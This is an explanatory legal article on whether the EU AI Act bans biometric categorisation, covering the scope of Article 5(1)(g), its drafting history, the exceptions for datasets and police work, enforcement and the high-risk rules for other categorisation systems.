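# Does the EU AI Act ban biometric categorisation?

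## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The claim that the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) bans biometric categorisation appears in news reports, in commentary and on at least one official EU page. Biometric categorisation means using AI to sort people into categories based on their faces, voices or other bodily data. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

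The EU AI Act bans only some biometric categorisation, so the general claim is wrong. Article 5(1)(g) prohibits biometric systems that categorise individuals to deduce or infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. It exempts some labelling and filtering of datasets. Other biometric categorisation remains legal under the Act, though much of it is subject to the rules for high-risk systems, a duty to inform the people concerned, or both.

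### Background

The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, a public guide from the body that represents the member states' governments, describes the four levels of risk into which the Act sorts uses of AI. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, carry no obligations under the Act. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, carry transparency duties, so that people know when they are dealing with AI or something it made. High-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or lending, are legal but must meet strict requirements, including on testing and human supervision. The Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. A 2026 amending law added a ban on generating non-consensual sexual content and child sexual abuse material.

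Most of the duties fall on providers, which develop a system and place it on the market or put it into service, and deployers, which use it. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act give the example of a company that develops a CV-screening tool (the provider) and a bank that uses it to screen applicants (the deployer).

A system's risk level under the Act depends on its intended purpose, so one technology can fall into several levels. The Act bans biometric categorisation for certain purposes, treats it as high-risk for others, and attaches a separate duty to inform. Summaries of the Act often draw the levels as a pyramid with a few examples in each layer, so readers tend to assume that each kind of system belongs to only one level.

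Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Recital 30, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the face and the fingerprint as examples; voice and gait also count. Article 3(40) defines biometric categorisation as assigning people to categories on the basis of such data. A camera at a shop entrance that estimates each visitor's age group does this, and it can do so without identifying them.

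Biometric identification, unlike categorisation, establishes who a person is by comparing their data with a database, as when police match faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Verification checks one person against one record, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. The Commission says the Act does not regulate verification. Remote identification is generally high-risk under the Act, which bans it only when police use it in real time in publicly accessible spaces, with narrow exceptions.

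### The claim in circulation

The most prominent example is the European Parliament's *EU AI Act*, an explainer for the general public. In April 2026 it listed four banned applications, and the third was "Biometric identification and categorisation of people", with no conditions. The page also said the bans "started to apply" on 2 February 2025, so someone had revised it after the negotiations ended and the final text became law.

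Both halves of the entry overstate the ban. Parliament largely corrects the overstatement about identification, because it lists real-time and remote systems in a separate entry and then explains that police may identify people after the event, for serious crimes, with a court's approval. It doesn't correct the overstatement about categorisation. It adds that "some exceptions may be allowed for law enforcement purposes", but the exceptions it describes all concern remote identification. A company that wanted to estimate customers' ages from their faces would conclude from this page that the Act bans this.

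The wording probably came from the explainer's own list of high-risk areas. L24's *EU AI Act*, a news site's repost of the explainer, preserves the text as it stood in early June 2023, before Parliament had voted on its negotiating position. The list of bans then had three entries, none of which mentioned categorisation. "Biometric identification and categorisation of natural persons" was the first of eight high-risk areas. By April 2026 it had gone from the high-risk list and appeared among the bans, with "natural persons" shortened to "people", while the other seven high-risk areas were unchanged word for word. The simplest explanation is that an editor moved it from one list to the other.

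If so, the move made both lists wrong. Annex III of the Act as adopted still lists eight high-risk areas, starting with biometrics. The European Commission's service desk for the Act lists three high-risk uses under that heading, including biometric categorisation. The explainer therefore overstates the ban and omits the rules that apply outside it.

The same claim also appeared in news coverage. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, and announced the result in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The release listed "biometric categorisation systems based on sensitive characteristics" among the banned applications. CorD Magazine's report on the vote instead described them as "systems that categorize individuals based on biometric data". The report follows the order of the press release and carries the same remark by Brando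 Benifei, one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, so it is probably a paraphrase. It puts the technical term into ordinary words but omits the condition that the systems be based on sensitive characteristics. The magazine's phrase is a rather good definition of biometric categorisation, but it makes the ban appear to cover all such systems.

Commentary had dropped the condition even earlier. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act*, published on 19 June 2023, listed "biometric categorisation, predictive policing and social scoring" among the harmful uses against which Parliament had upheld "red lines". The article described Parliament's negotiating position, not finished law, but that position also limited the ban on biometric categorisation. The same sentence in the article did include a limit for emotion recognition ("in key sectors").

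A separate mistake that month was about timing. Computer Weekly's *EU AI act passes a significant milestone* kept the words "sensitive characteristics" in the body, but its opening summary said the Act "will ban" the use of AI to profile people by race or gender. Parliament had only fixed its position for talks with the member states, and gender was dropped during those talks.

### How the text changed, 2021 to 2024

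The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no ban on biometric categorisation. García Majado's *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* says it would have prohibited subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, certain social scoring by public authorities, and certain real-time remote identification by police. Article 1(d) of the proposal put biometric categorisation under "harmonised transparency rules", along with chatbots and emotion recognition, according to the official record of the later amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Anyone using a biometric categorisation system would have had to inform the people exposed to it. EY's *Biometric systems in the forthcoming EU Artificial Intelligence* says the reason was a specific risk of impersonation or deception.

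The proposal's list of high-risk uses helps to explain the confusion that followed. The first area in the list was titled "Biometric identification and categorisation of natural persons", but the only use set out under that title was remote identification. The early version of Parliament's explainer reproduced the title. In February 2023, Parliament's lead negotiators wanted to extend the entry to further uses, such as the avatar-making app Lensa, according to Biometric Update's *New compromise amendments for EU AI Act high-risk areas*.

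The call for a ban came from outside the legislature, from the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, adopted on 18 June 2021 in response to the proposal, recommended a ban on AI that uses biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, political or sexual orientation, or any other ground of discrimination in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The ban would have applied to both public authorities and private entities. Article 21 also names age, disability and language, so the recommended ban was far wider than the one the EU eventually adopted. It would have covered, for example, using biometrics to estimate a shopper's age.

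EDPB-EDPS ended the paragraph with a short form of their demand: "'biometric categorization' should be prohibited under Article 5." The meaning is clear enough after the preceding sentence, which sets out the grounds, but quoted alone this is the claim itself, in an official document, three years before the Act became law. García Majado also mentions calls for more bans from the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, and from 123 organisations that signed a civil society statement in 2021.

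Parliament took up the demand in part. On 14 June 2023 it adopted amendments that would have banned biometric categorisation systems using sensitive characteristics. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) gives gender, race, ethnicity, citizenship status, religion and political orientation as examples. The same amendments would still have allowed some other biometric inference. Bird & Bird's *Biometrics under the EU AI Act* quotes a new recital, 33a, under which systems that infer personal characteristics from biometric data would be high-risk, "with the exception of those which are prohibited". The Council proposed no new bans. None of the three institutions that make EU law, then, ever adopted a text that banned biometric categorisation as a whole, so the unqualified claim is no more accurate about an earlier draft than about the Act.

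Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023. Parliament's announcement, also headed *Artificial Intelligence Act*, again referred to systems that use "sensitive characteristics", but the examples were now political, religious and philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation and race. It no longer listed gender, citizenship status or, as a separate item, ethnicity. The final text replaced the examples with a closed list, which added trade union membership and sex life, and tied the ban to what a system is meant to "deduce or infer". The Council adopted the Act on 21 May 2024.

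### Does a short summary have to drop the limit?

Other short summaries of the ban give more detail, so it is hard to excuse the explainer for not listing the six traits and the exception on the grounds that a page for the general public has to be brief. The Commission covers the ban in one entry in a list of seven. That entry refers to biometric categorisation "to deduce or infer" certain traits, names them with the minor omission of sex life, and adds that labelling and filtering of datasets remain possible. The European Parliament's Legislative Observatory, its database of legislative procedures, lists all the traits in its summary of the adopted text.

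Shorter descriptions can also be accurate. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*, reporting on the December 2023 deal, limits the claim with one word by referring to "some kinds of biometric categorization". The Estonian guide *Risk levels*, from inimoigustegiid.ee, has "biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics", which is one word longer than Parliament's faulty entry. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch lists the practice under "Partially banned". Gulf Times' *EU sets out guidance on banning harmful AI uses* avoids the technical term and says the EU will not allow systems that claim to infer political opinions or sexual orientation from a face, which is accurate but omits most of the list.

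The explainer also had space for more detail. Its entry on manipulation includes an example about voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children, and its entry on social scoring explains the term. The Council kept its guide brief by giving examples of banned practices and leaving out biometric categorisation, so readers learn less from it but are not told anything false.

Even "sensitive characteristics", the phrase Parliament used in its press releases, is a loose description of the law. Many people would count gender, age, disability or health as sensitive, but none of them is on the list in Article 5(1)(g).

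## What exactly does Article 5(1)(g) ban?

Article 5(1)(g) applies to systems that "categorise individually natural persons" from their biometric data in order "to deduce or infer" one of six listed traits: race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. "Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, as opposed to companies.

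The most detailed official reading is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The Commission published these prohibitions guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority, but the Commission wrote them partly to guide the authorities that enforce it. It splits the ban into five conditions:

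1. Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
5. It does so to deduce or infer a listed trait.

The ban covers only systems that meet all five.

### Supply and use

A provider places a system on the market when it first supplies the system commercially in the EU, for money or free of charge, as a device, a download or an online service. Putting a system into service means supplying it to a deployer for first use, or building it for one's own use. The European Commission interprets "use" broadly to include misuse the provider has forbidden.

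A company that sells employers an online service for guessing job applicants' religion from their photos meets this condition, and so does an employer who uses the service. A university lab that builds the same model and tests it only on its own computers does not, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. That exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the lab would lose it if it tried the model on passers-by.

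The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it. But it doesn't stop European companies from selling banned systems to customers outside the EU, which AlgorithmWatch calls a "dangerous loophole". The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The European Commission says the bans also apply to general-purpose systems, such as chatbots that accept images. A user could ask one to guess a stranger's religion from a photo, though nobody designed it for that. Because this ban depends on a specific purpose, the Commission accepts that providers may have to rely mainly on instructions, human oversight and terms of use that exclude the practice. It also expects them to act if they learn of misuse. A company that used the chatbot to sort its customers by religion would itself be breaking the ban,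 whatever the terms of use. A private individual who did the same out of curiosity would not, because the Act puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

### Categorisation and ancillary features

An advertising display that chooses adverts by the viewer's apparent age or gender meets the second condition, but an airport gate that only checks a traveller's face against their passport photo does not.

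The definition in Article 3(40) also excludes any system that is both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Recital 16 describes an ancillary feature as one that is intrinsically linked to the main service and, for technical reasons, cannot be used without it. A company must not add the feature to get around the Act.

The European Commission gives the example of an online shop's filter that analyses a customer's face or body to show how a product would look on them. The filter has no use apart from selling the product. Filters that let people alter their photos and videos on a social network could also qualify. The Commission explains why these filters are ancillary but not why they are strictly necessary. The most likely reason is that software can't fit a pair of glasses to a face without analysing the face.

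Political advertising based on face analysis fails the same test. The Commission describes a system that analyses the faces in photos uploaded to a social media platform, guesses people's political orientation and sends them targeted messages. It accepts that the analysis may be ancillary to the advertising, but says it is not strictly necessary for technical reasons. A platform can deliver a political advert without analysing anyone's face. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a system that guesses users' sexual orientation from their photos to choose adverts for them. Both systems therefore count as biometric categorisation, and since they also meet the other conditions, the Act bans them.

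### Individuals and groups

The ban applies only to systems that categorise people individually, so it does not cover a system that categorises a whole group without looking at the individuals in it. The European Commission gives no detailed example under point (g), but its discussion of emotion recognition describes a similar case, in which a crowd-monitoring system analyses the general noise and mood at a venue without inferring anything about any particular person.

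"Attribute estimation", by contrast, meets the condition. It uses software to estimate traits such as age, gender and ethnicity from people's faces, height, or skin, eye and hair colour. The Commission lists it as an example of individual categorisation. A shop may want only totals, such as the share of visitors who are women, but the software first has to classify each visitor.

*Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, correctly explains that the ban does not cover systems that categorise only an entire group, but wrongly gives attribute estimation as an example of such systems. Its description of the technology, including its mention of scars and tattoos, closely follows the Commission's examples of systems that categorise people individually.

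The mistake is understandable, because the Commission says the ban does not apply if individual categorisation is not the "purpose or outcome" of the system, and a shop that keeps only totals could argue that its system meets this condition. But the Commission describes attribute estimation as a way to "count demographics", so it evidently had this kind of counting in mind when it chose the example.

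The mistake doesn't change whether the ban applies to age and gender, because neither is a listed trait. It could matter a great deal for ethnicity. A retailer who relied on the analysis might install cameras that sort customers by ethnicity, believing the ban doesn't cover them. On the Commission's reading, those cameras categorise individuals, so they are illegal if inferring ethnicity counts as inferring race. People therefore understate the ban as well as overstate it, even when they have its main point right. The Future of Privacy Forum also correctly concludes that the Act prohibits certain inferences, not biometric categorisation as such.

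### Biometric data

The ban covers only systems that use data about people's bodies or bodily behaviour. Unlike the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the Act does not require biometric data to allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Voice measurements can therefore count even if they are too coarse to identify the speaker.

Typing rhythm and DNA can supply biometric data too. The European Commission excludes categorisation by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, and by social media activity. Software that guesses people's religion from the shape of their faces therefore meets the biometric data condition, but software that guesses it from a headscarf or a cross does not. The Commission treats tattoos as biometric, since its examples of banned systems include one that claims to deduce religious orientation from "tattoos or faces".

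The same distinction applies to political profiling. Point (g) covers a system that infers people's political opinions from their faces, but not one that infers them from what they post. Other EU law, including the GDPR and anti-discrimination rules, may still prohibit practices that point (g) does not cover.

### Inferring a listed trait

The last condition concerns the system's purpose. The European Commission says point (g) prohibits only systems whose objective is to deduce or infer one of the listed traits. A system that sorts faces by religion meets this condition. Age is not a listed trait, so a display that sorts faces by age does not meet it, though other rules of the Act may apply.

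A system can fall within the ban even if its guesses are worthless. The Commission's examples are systems claimed to be capable of deducing race from a voice, or religion from a face. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on the provider's promotional and sales material, so a brochure can help bring a product within the ban. This fits the harm the Commission describes, which includes refusing someone a service because they are "considered to be of a certain race", since such a refusal does the same damage if the guess is wrong.

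Race is harder to separate from appearance. The Commission says the Act prohibits a system that claims to deduce race from a voice, but not one that categorises people by skin or eye colour, or one that analyses the DNA of crime victims to learn about their origin. It gives no reason. Categorising by skin colour is probably allowed because the system records something visible and draws no further conclusion. Working out someone's origin from their DNA is an inference, so that example may rest instead on the exception for datasets and police work.

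Allowing systems to sort people by skin colour leaves a gap in the ban. A nightclub that turned away everyone its cameras classed as dark-skinned would be doing what the ban is meant to prevent, even if its software never labelled anyone by race. The Future of Privacy Forum raises the general problem of systems designed to avoid explicitly inferring a sensitive trait while producing similar results. A regulator could answer that the nightclub's real objective was to infer race, whatever the categories were called, and discrimination law could apply in any case. But the Commission does not explain when skin colour becomes a stand-in for race.

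It is unclear whether "race" in point (g) includes ethnicity. Article 9(1) of the GDPR protects data about "racial or ethnic origin", whereas point (g) mentions only race. The difference would matter for software that claimed to tell Basques from other Spaniards by their faces. The drafting history favours a narrow reading that excludes ethnicity, since lawmakers had the GDPR's wording available, and Parliament's 2023 examples named ethnicity separately before it was dropped. But race and ethnicity overlap so much that a ban on inferring race would be easy to evade if it left out ethnicity. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, uses "ethnicity" where the Act has "race". The European Commission leaves the question open, because it includes ethnicity in its example of attribute estimation but adds that the ban covers the example only if all the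 conditions are met. Until a court rules, a company would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading.

Consent does not lift the ban. The GDPR allows some processing of sensitive data if the person explicitly agrees, but point (g) has no such exception. A dating app that inferred its users' sexual orientation from their photos would therefore fall under the ban even if every user had agreed. The Commission says point (g) further restricts what data protection law permits. The Future of Privacy Forum wants more guidance on this, because the Act also provides that it does not affect the GDPR.

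### Traits missing from the list

The list omits several traits on which people commonly face discrimination, including gender, age and disability. In 2021, before the list existed, the EU's two data protection bodies called for a ban that also covered these traits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they also wanted to ban all automated recognition of human features, including faces, gait and voices, in publicly accessible spaces.

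The case for a longer list is that the reasons for the ban apply just as well to other traits. The European Commission says sorting people by race or by sexual or political orientation violates human dignity and threatens privacy and equal treatment. A customer refused a loan because a bank's camera classed them as disabled would suffer the same kind of harm as one refused because of their presumed race. The Commission gives no reason for treating the two cases differently.

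It does give reasons that support a narrow ban in general. It aims to interpret the prohibitions proportionately, protecting rights while promoting innovation and legal certainty. It also describes uses of other traits that few people would want to outlaw, such as labelling images of child abuse by age and gender to help identify the victims. A ban on inferring disability might also catch medical software that looks for signs of disease in how a patient walks. Lawmakers could have written exceptions for such uses, as they did for emotion recognition at work and in education, which the Act permits for medical or safety reasons. Instead, they put biometric categorisation by some other sensitive traits under the high-risk rules.

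Some governments also oppose longer lists of bans on principle. During talks on a law to amend the Act, Finland objected that adding prohibited practices could delay the legislation and reduce predictability, according to comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Finland was commenting on bans in general, not on gender or disability.

### The 2026 amendments, fines and enforcement

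That law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change point (g). The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) adds only the new bans on sexual content and some paragraphs explaining them to Article 5. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Point (g) has the same wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, which reproduces the original provision, and in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act.

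A provider or deployer that breaks the ban in point (g) can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for large companies with a turnover above €500 million. For smaller businesses the lower figure applies, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. Each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined, and how much. The limit for EU institutions is €1.5 million.

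National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. They can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and they can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system (JURIST). They may act on their own initiative or on a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can file.

The Omnibus did change who handles some cases. Under the Council of the EU's text, the AI Office, part of the Commission, is solely responsible for systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a major social network guessed its users' politics from their photos, the case would go to the AI Office. If an outside political consultancy did the same with its own software, a national authority would normally be responsible.

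The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission noted in a 2026 review of the list of prohibited practices that the rules for enforcing the bans would apply only from 2 August 2026. Member states were then still designating their authorities, though the deadline was 2 August 2025. The Commission's own powers to investigate and enforce the bans also began on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). By early December 2026, no fine or formal case under point (g) had become public.

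## What does the exception for datasets and police work allow?

Under the exception at the end of Article 5(1)(g), the ban does not cover "any labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". On the most convincing reading, anyone may label or filter such a dataset, in some cases even by a listed trait such as race. Some critics say the exception also exempts the police from the ban altogether. That reading is probably wrong, but the wording makes it arguable.

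### One exception or two?

The words "in the area of law enforcement" come at the end of the sentence, so it is unclear how much of it they apply to. If they apply to everything before them, only the police can use the exception, and a company that labelled photos by race to check its training data for bias would break the ban. If they apply only to "categorising", anyone can use the exception for labelling and filtering, but only the police can use the one for categorising.

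Recital 30 makes it very unlikely that only the police can use the exception. It describes the sorting of datasets as something "which can for example be used in the area of law enforcement", and "for example" would make little sense if nobody else could use the exception. The European Commission takes the same view in its prohibitions guidelines, which say the exception covers labelling and filtering "including" for law enforcement and give examples from recruitment and medicine. One paragraph of the guidelines omits "including" and cites the wrong ban, the one on emotion recognition, but that paragraph only introduces a police example.

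The German text also supports reading the provision as two exceptions. In the version reproduced by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the exception covers "die Kennzeichnung oder Filterung" (labelling or filtering) of datasets "oder die Kategorisierung" (or the categorising) of biometric data in law enforcement. The second "die" starts a new phrase, so the reference to law enforcement most naturally applies only to categorising. All official language versions of an EU law have equal force, so the German wording is evidence of what the English means, but not proof.

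Recital 30 does not quite match the article. It exempts labelling, filtering and categorisation of lawfully acquired datasets, and limits none of the three to the police. The difference matters a lot for the police, because the article itself does not require the data they categorise to come from a lawfully acquired dataset. It hardly matters for companies, because labelling a photo by race is much the same as categorising it by race.

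### Labelling data to reduce bias

The European Commission gives the example of a hiring system that is less likely to invite members of an ethnic group to interview because that group had worse outcomes in its training data. To find and correct the problem, the developer has to know which records belong to which group. Software could sort past applicants' photos by apparent ethnicity, and the developer could then compare the groups' outcomes and add examples for any group that has too few.

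Without the exception, the sorting could break the ban if inferring ethnicity counts as inferring race. The Commission says labelling by sensitive traits may be necessary to prevent discrimination, and that the Act may even require it for high-risk systems.

The Commission also says doctors may need to sort patients' images by skin or eye colour, for instance to diagnose cancer. This example is less useful, because on the Commission's own reading the ban doesn't cover such sorting, so doctors would not need an exception.

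After saying that the labelling is exempt, the Commission confusingly adds that the ban applies only where biometric data is categorised to infer a listed trait. Read literally, this would bring labelling by race back under the ban, and the exception would permit only what was already legal. The Commission can't have meant that, since its hiring example depends on labels for ethnic groups. It may have been distinguishing between labels that correct a dataset and labels used to draw conclusions about particular people.

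If so, a recruiter who used the same labels to reject applicants would lose the exception's protection. The Act does not state this limit. It refers to "any" labelling, and a shop's collection of customer photos is also a dataset. A shop that labelled those photos by presumed religion could claim the exception, and a court would have to reject the claim on the ground that the shop was really categorising its customers.

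### Sorting images of child abuse

The European Commission's main police example is a collection of files suspected of containing child sexual abuse material. AI systems first detect and redact sensitive data in the images. Officers can then filter the images by the victims' age, gender, eye and hair colour, scars and other marks to help identify the children or link cases. They can also sort images of abusers' hands by finger length, markings or tattoos to help find suspects.

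None of these features is a listed trait, so the police could probably do all of this without the exception. The example confirms that such work is legal, but not whether the police may label images by race or religion.

The Commission gives the example of analysing crime victims' DNA, which may fall under the exception for police work. This example comes closer to inferring race, but it concerns samples from a criminal investigation and does not mean that the police may sort people as they walk past a camera.

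### What does "lawfully acquired" demand?

The Act does not define "lawfully acquired", but Recital 30 explains it as acquired "in line with Union or national law". For a company, that mainly means having a valid ground under the GDPR for collecting the images. For the police, it means complying with national rules on evidence and the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for criminal justice. Police who lawfully seize a suspect's hard drive have lawfully acquired the images on it, even if the suspect had no right to possess them. A company that scraped faces indiscriminately from the internet to build a facial recognition database could not meet the condition, because Article 5(1)(e) bans that practice.

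Both the acquisition of the data and the labelling must be lawful. Recital 30 exempts only "lawful" labelling, and Article 5(8) leaves prohibitions in other EU laws in place. The Future of Privacy Forum points to a case involving Meta in which the Court of Justice held that processing which can reveal sensitive information counts as processing sensitive data. A company that labels applicants' photos by ethnicity therefore needs a ground under Article 9 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent.

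### Can the police sort people by a listed trait?

AlgorithmWatch says the ban "does not apply to law enforcement authorities". In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, an investigation based on internal Council documents, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) write that police "will be free to use the systems" and to buy image data from private companies. In *AI ACT, pratiche vietate e controlli alle frontiere esterne dell'Unione europea*, Di Gianni (2026) also treats the exception as covering categorisation systems used in law enforcement, and links it to risks for migrants' personal data.

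The wording offers some support for these critics' argument. The part about police work refers only to "biometric data", and a camera pointed at a demonstration produces biometric data. If software sorted the marchers by presumed religion, the police could argue that they were categorising biometric data in the area of law enforcement.

The most direct evidence is Recital 30, which limits the exception to datasets. Its example is sorting images by hair or eye colour, which is very different from screening a crowd. The European Commission likewise describes an exception for datasets and mentions no wider freedom for the police to categorise people. A recital cannot override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording.

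Other recitals provide a stronger argument that the exception does not exempt every police force in the EU from the ban. Recital 3 says the Act contains specific rules on the use of biometric categorisation for law enforcement. Recitals 40 and 41 exempt Ireland and Denmark from point (g) where it applies to police and criminal justice work, which would have been unnecessary if all police were already exempt.

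The drafting history also counts against the critics' reading. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published a text that the Council presented during the final negotiations in December 2023. It would have allowed categorisation by listed traits if they had "a direct link with a specific crime or threat", as with certain religiously or politically motivated crimes. That wording is not in the Act. If the critics are right, the member states failed to get a conditional exception but got an unconditional one, even though Parliament was pressing for more bans. That is unlikely, though possible because experts still had to draft the final wording after the political deal.

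Maggiore and colleagues also quote a French government document from November 2023. France wanted the law to allow searches for people who showed their religion or politics, for instance with a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. On the Commission's reading, badges and other accessories are not biometric data, so even without the exception, point (g) would not stop the police from searching footage for them.

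Italy's government has taken a narrow view of the exception. In June 2026 it sent parliament a draft decree on police use of AI, published as the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). Article 7 would let police label, filter and categorise lawfully acquired biometric datasets only if they do not aim to infer the listed traits. The results could not be the sole basis for a decision that harms someone's legal position, and police would have to prevent their reuse for incompatible purposes. The government says the article restates what the Act already allows. Its view does not bind other governments, but it shows that a state with an interest in police powers can accept the narrow reading.

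The exception is harder to apply to recorded footage than to live cameras. Police who film a demonstration and run the software that evening have a dataset, which they may well have acquired lawfully. For facial recognition, the Act defines "real-time" to include short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting briefly. It has no similar rule for categorisation, so sorting stored footage by presumed religion might fall within the exception, unless the courts read it as narrowly as Italy does.

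Other laws would still limit what the police could do with the results. The Law Enforcement Directive prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because national constitutional laws also protect fundamental rights. But Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel said that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

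The exception also does not cover everything state authorities do. The Act defines law enforcement as work by or for law enforcement authorities to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes or carry out sentences, including protection against threats to public security. An immigration office could not use the exception to guess asylum seekers' religion from their faces only to test their asylum claims.

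### Ireland and Denmark

Ireland and Denmark have special positions under the EU treaties, so neither is bound by point (g) where it applies to the use of biometric categorisation for police cooperation or judicial cooperation in criminal matters. *Recital 40* of the Act covers Ireland and *Recital 41* covers Denmark. According to the law firm William Fry, Ireland's exemption reflects its wish to keep control over policing and criminal justice.

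Ireland's exemption, unlike Denmark's, applies only where Ireland is not bound by EU rules on police or judicial cooperation that require compliance with the EU's data protection provisions. If Ireland has joined a cooperation scheme with such rules, the ban applies to the data its police process under that scheme. The European Commission describes Ireland's exemption in a footnote to its guidelines and mentions only real-time facial recognition and similar identification, but Recital 40 also includes biometric categorisation.

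The ban still applies to companies in both countries. An employer in Dublin may not use software to guess job applicants' religion from their faces. Selling such software to the Danish police could also break the ban, because the exemption concerns police use and point (g) separately prohibits placing a banned system on the market.

### National security and military uses

The Act excludes systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission explains that this exclusion depends on the purpose of the work, regardless of who carries it out. A private contractor working for an intelligence agency can therefore fall outside the Act, while a police force investigating a robbery cannot. EU security agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex, remain subject to the Act.

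The national security exclusion applies only when a system is sold or used exclusively for that purpose. A company that sells the same system for national security and police work must comply with the Act. If an intelligence agency lends its system to the police for a criminal investigation, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

But national security and law enforcement overlap. The Court of Justice counts terrorism as a threat to national security, while the Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security. The digital rights group CDT Europe (2024) says that searching for a terrorism suspect at a large gathering could fall under either. It warns that police could avoid the Act's limits on real-time identification by citing national security. They could try the same with biometric categorisation, for example when sorting a crowd by presumed religion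 to look for a suspect.

In November 2022 France's representative told other member states that the national security exclusion "must be maintained at all costs", according to minutes obtained by Maggiore and colleagues. But the Court of Justice has held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that the Court interprets the exception very restrictively and expects states to justify relying on it. A police force that sorted a crowd by religion would therefore need to show that national security was its only purpose.

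## Which rules apply to biometric categorisation that is not banned?

Biometric categorisation systems that the AI Act does not ban are high-risk if they infer certain sensitive traits, such as a person's health, and will then have to meet strict requirements from 2 December 2027. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use biometric categorisation have had to inform the people exposed to it, whether or not the system is high-risk.

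### Which systems are high-risk?

Point 1(b) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers systems intended for biometric categorisation "according to sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics", if they infer those attributes. The Act does not define "sensitive or protected", so it is unclear how many traits the phrase covers.

On the narrow reading, the high-risk classification covers only the special categories of data in Article 9(1) of the GDPR. Recital 54 supports this reading because it refers to characteristics protected under that article. The European Commission also adopts it in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The ban already covers most of the traits in Article 9(1), so the Commission says the ones that matter for the high-risk classification are ethnic origin, genetic data and health.

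On the wide reading, "protected" also includes traits that anti-discrimination law protects, such as age, sex and disability. The best argument for this reading is that the annex says "sensitive or protected", and "protected" adds little if both words refer to Article 9(1). The annex also outranks the recital. The two readings differ less on disability, because Recital 35 of the GDPR counts information about a disability as health data, which Article 9(1) covers. In practice, the dispute is mostly about age and sex.

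The narrow reading is more likely to be right. Recital 54 addresses this entry, and lawmakers who wanted to make every camera that estimates people's ages high-risk would probably have said so. But the Commission's view is not binding, and the guidelines containing it are still a draft, published on 19 May 2026. In September 2026 the Commission's service desk page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as awaiting formal adoption, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

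The draft's clearest example of a high-risk system is one that analyses how patients walk, infers whether they have a disease that affects movement, and sorts them by the stage of the disease. It uses biometric data (gait) to categorise people by a sensitive trait (health).

A more surprising example is an airport system that uses cameras to analyse travellers' faces and gait as they move between terminals, and sorts them by characteristics such as ethnic origin. The airport uses the results to build aggregate passenger profiles or for "targeted operational measures". The Commission classes this system as high-risk, which implies that the ban on inferring race does not cover ethnic origin. The Commission had left that question open in its prohibitions guidelines. An airport that relied on the example would still be taking a serious risk, because the Commission does not explain how software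 could infer ethnic origin without inferring race.

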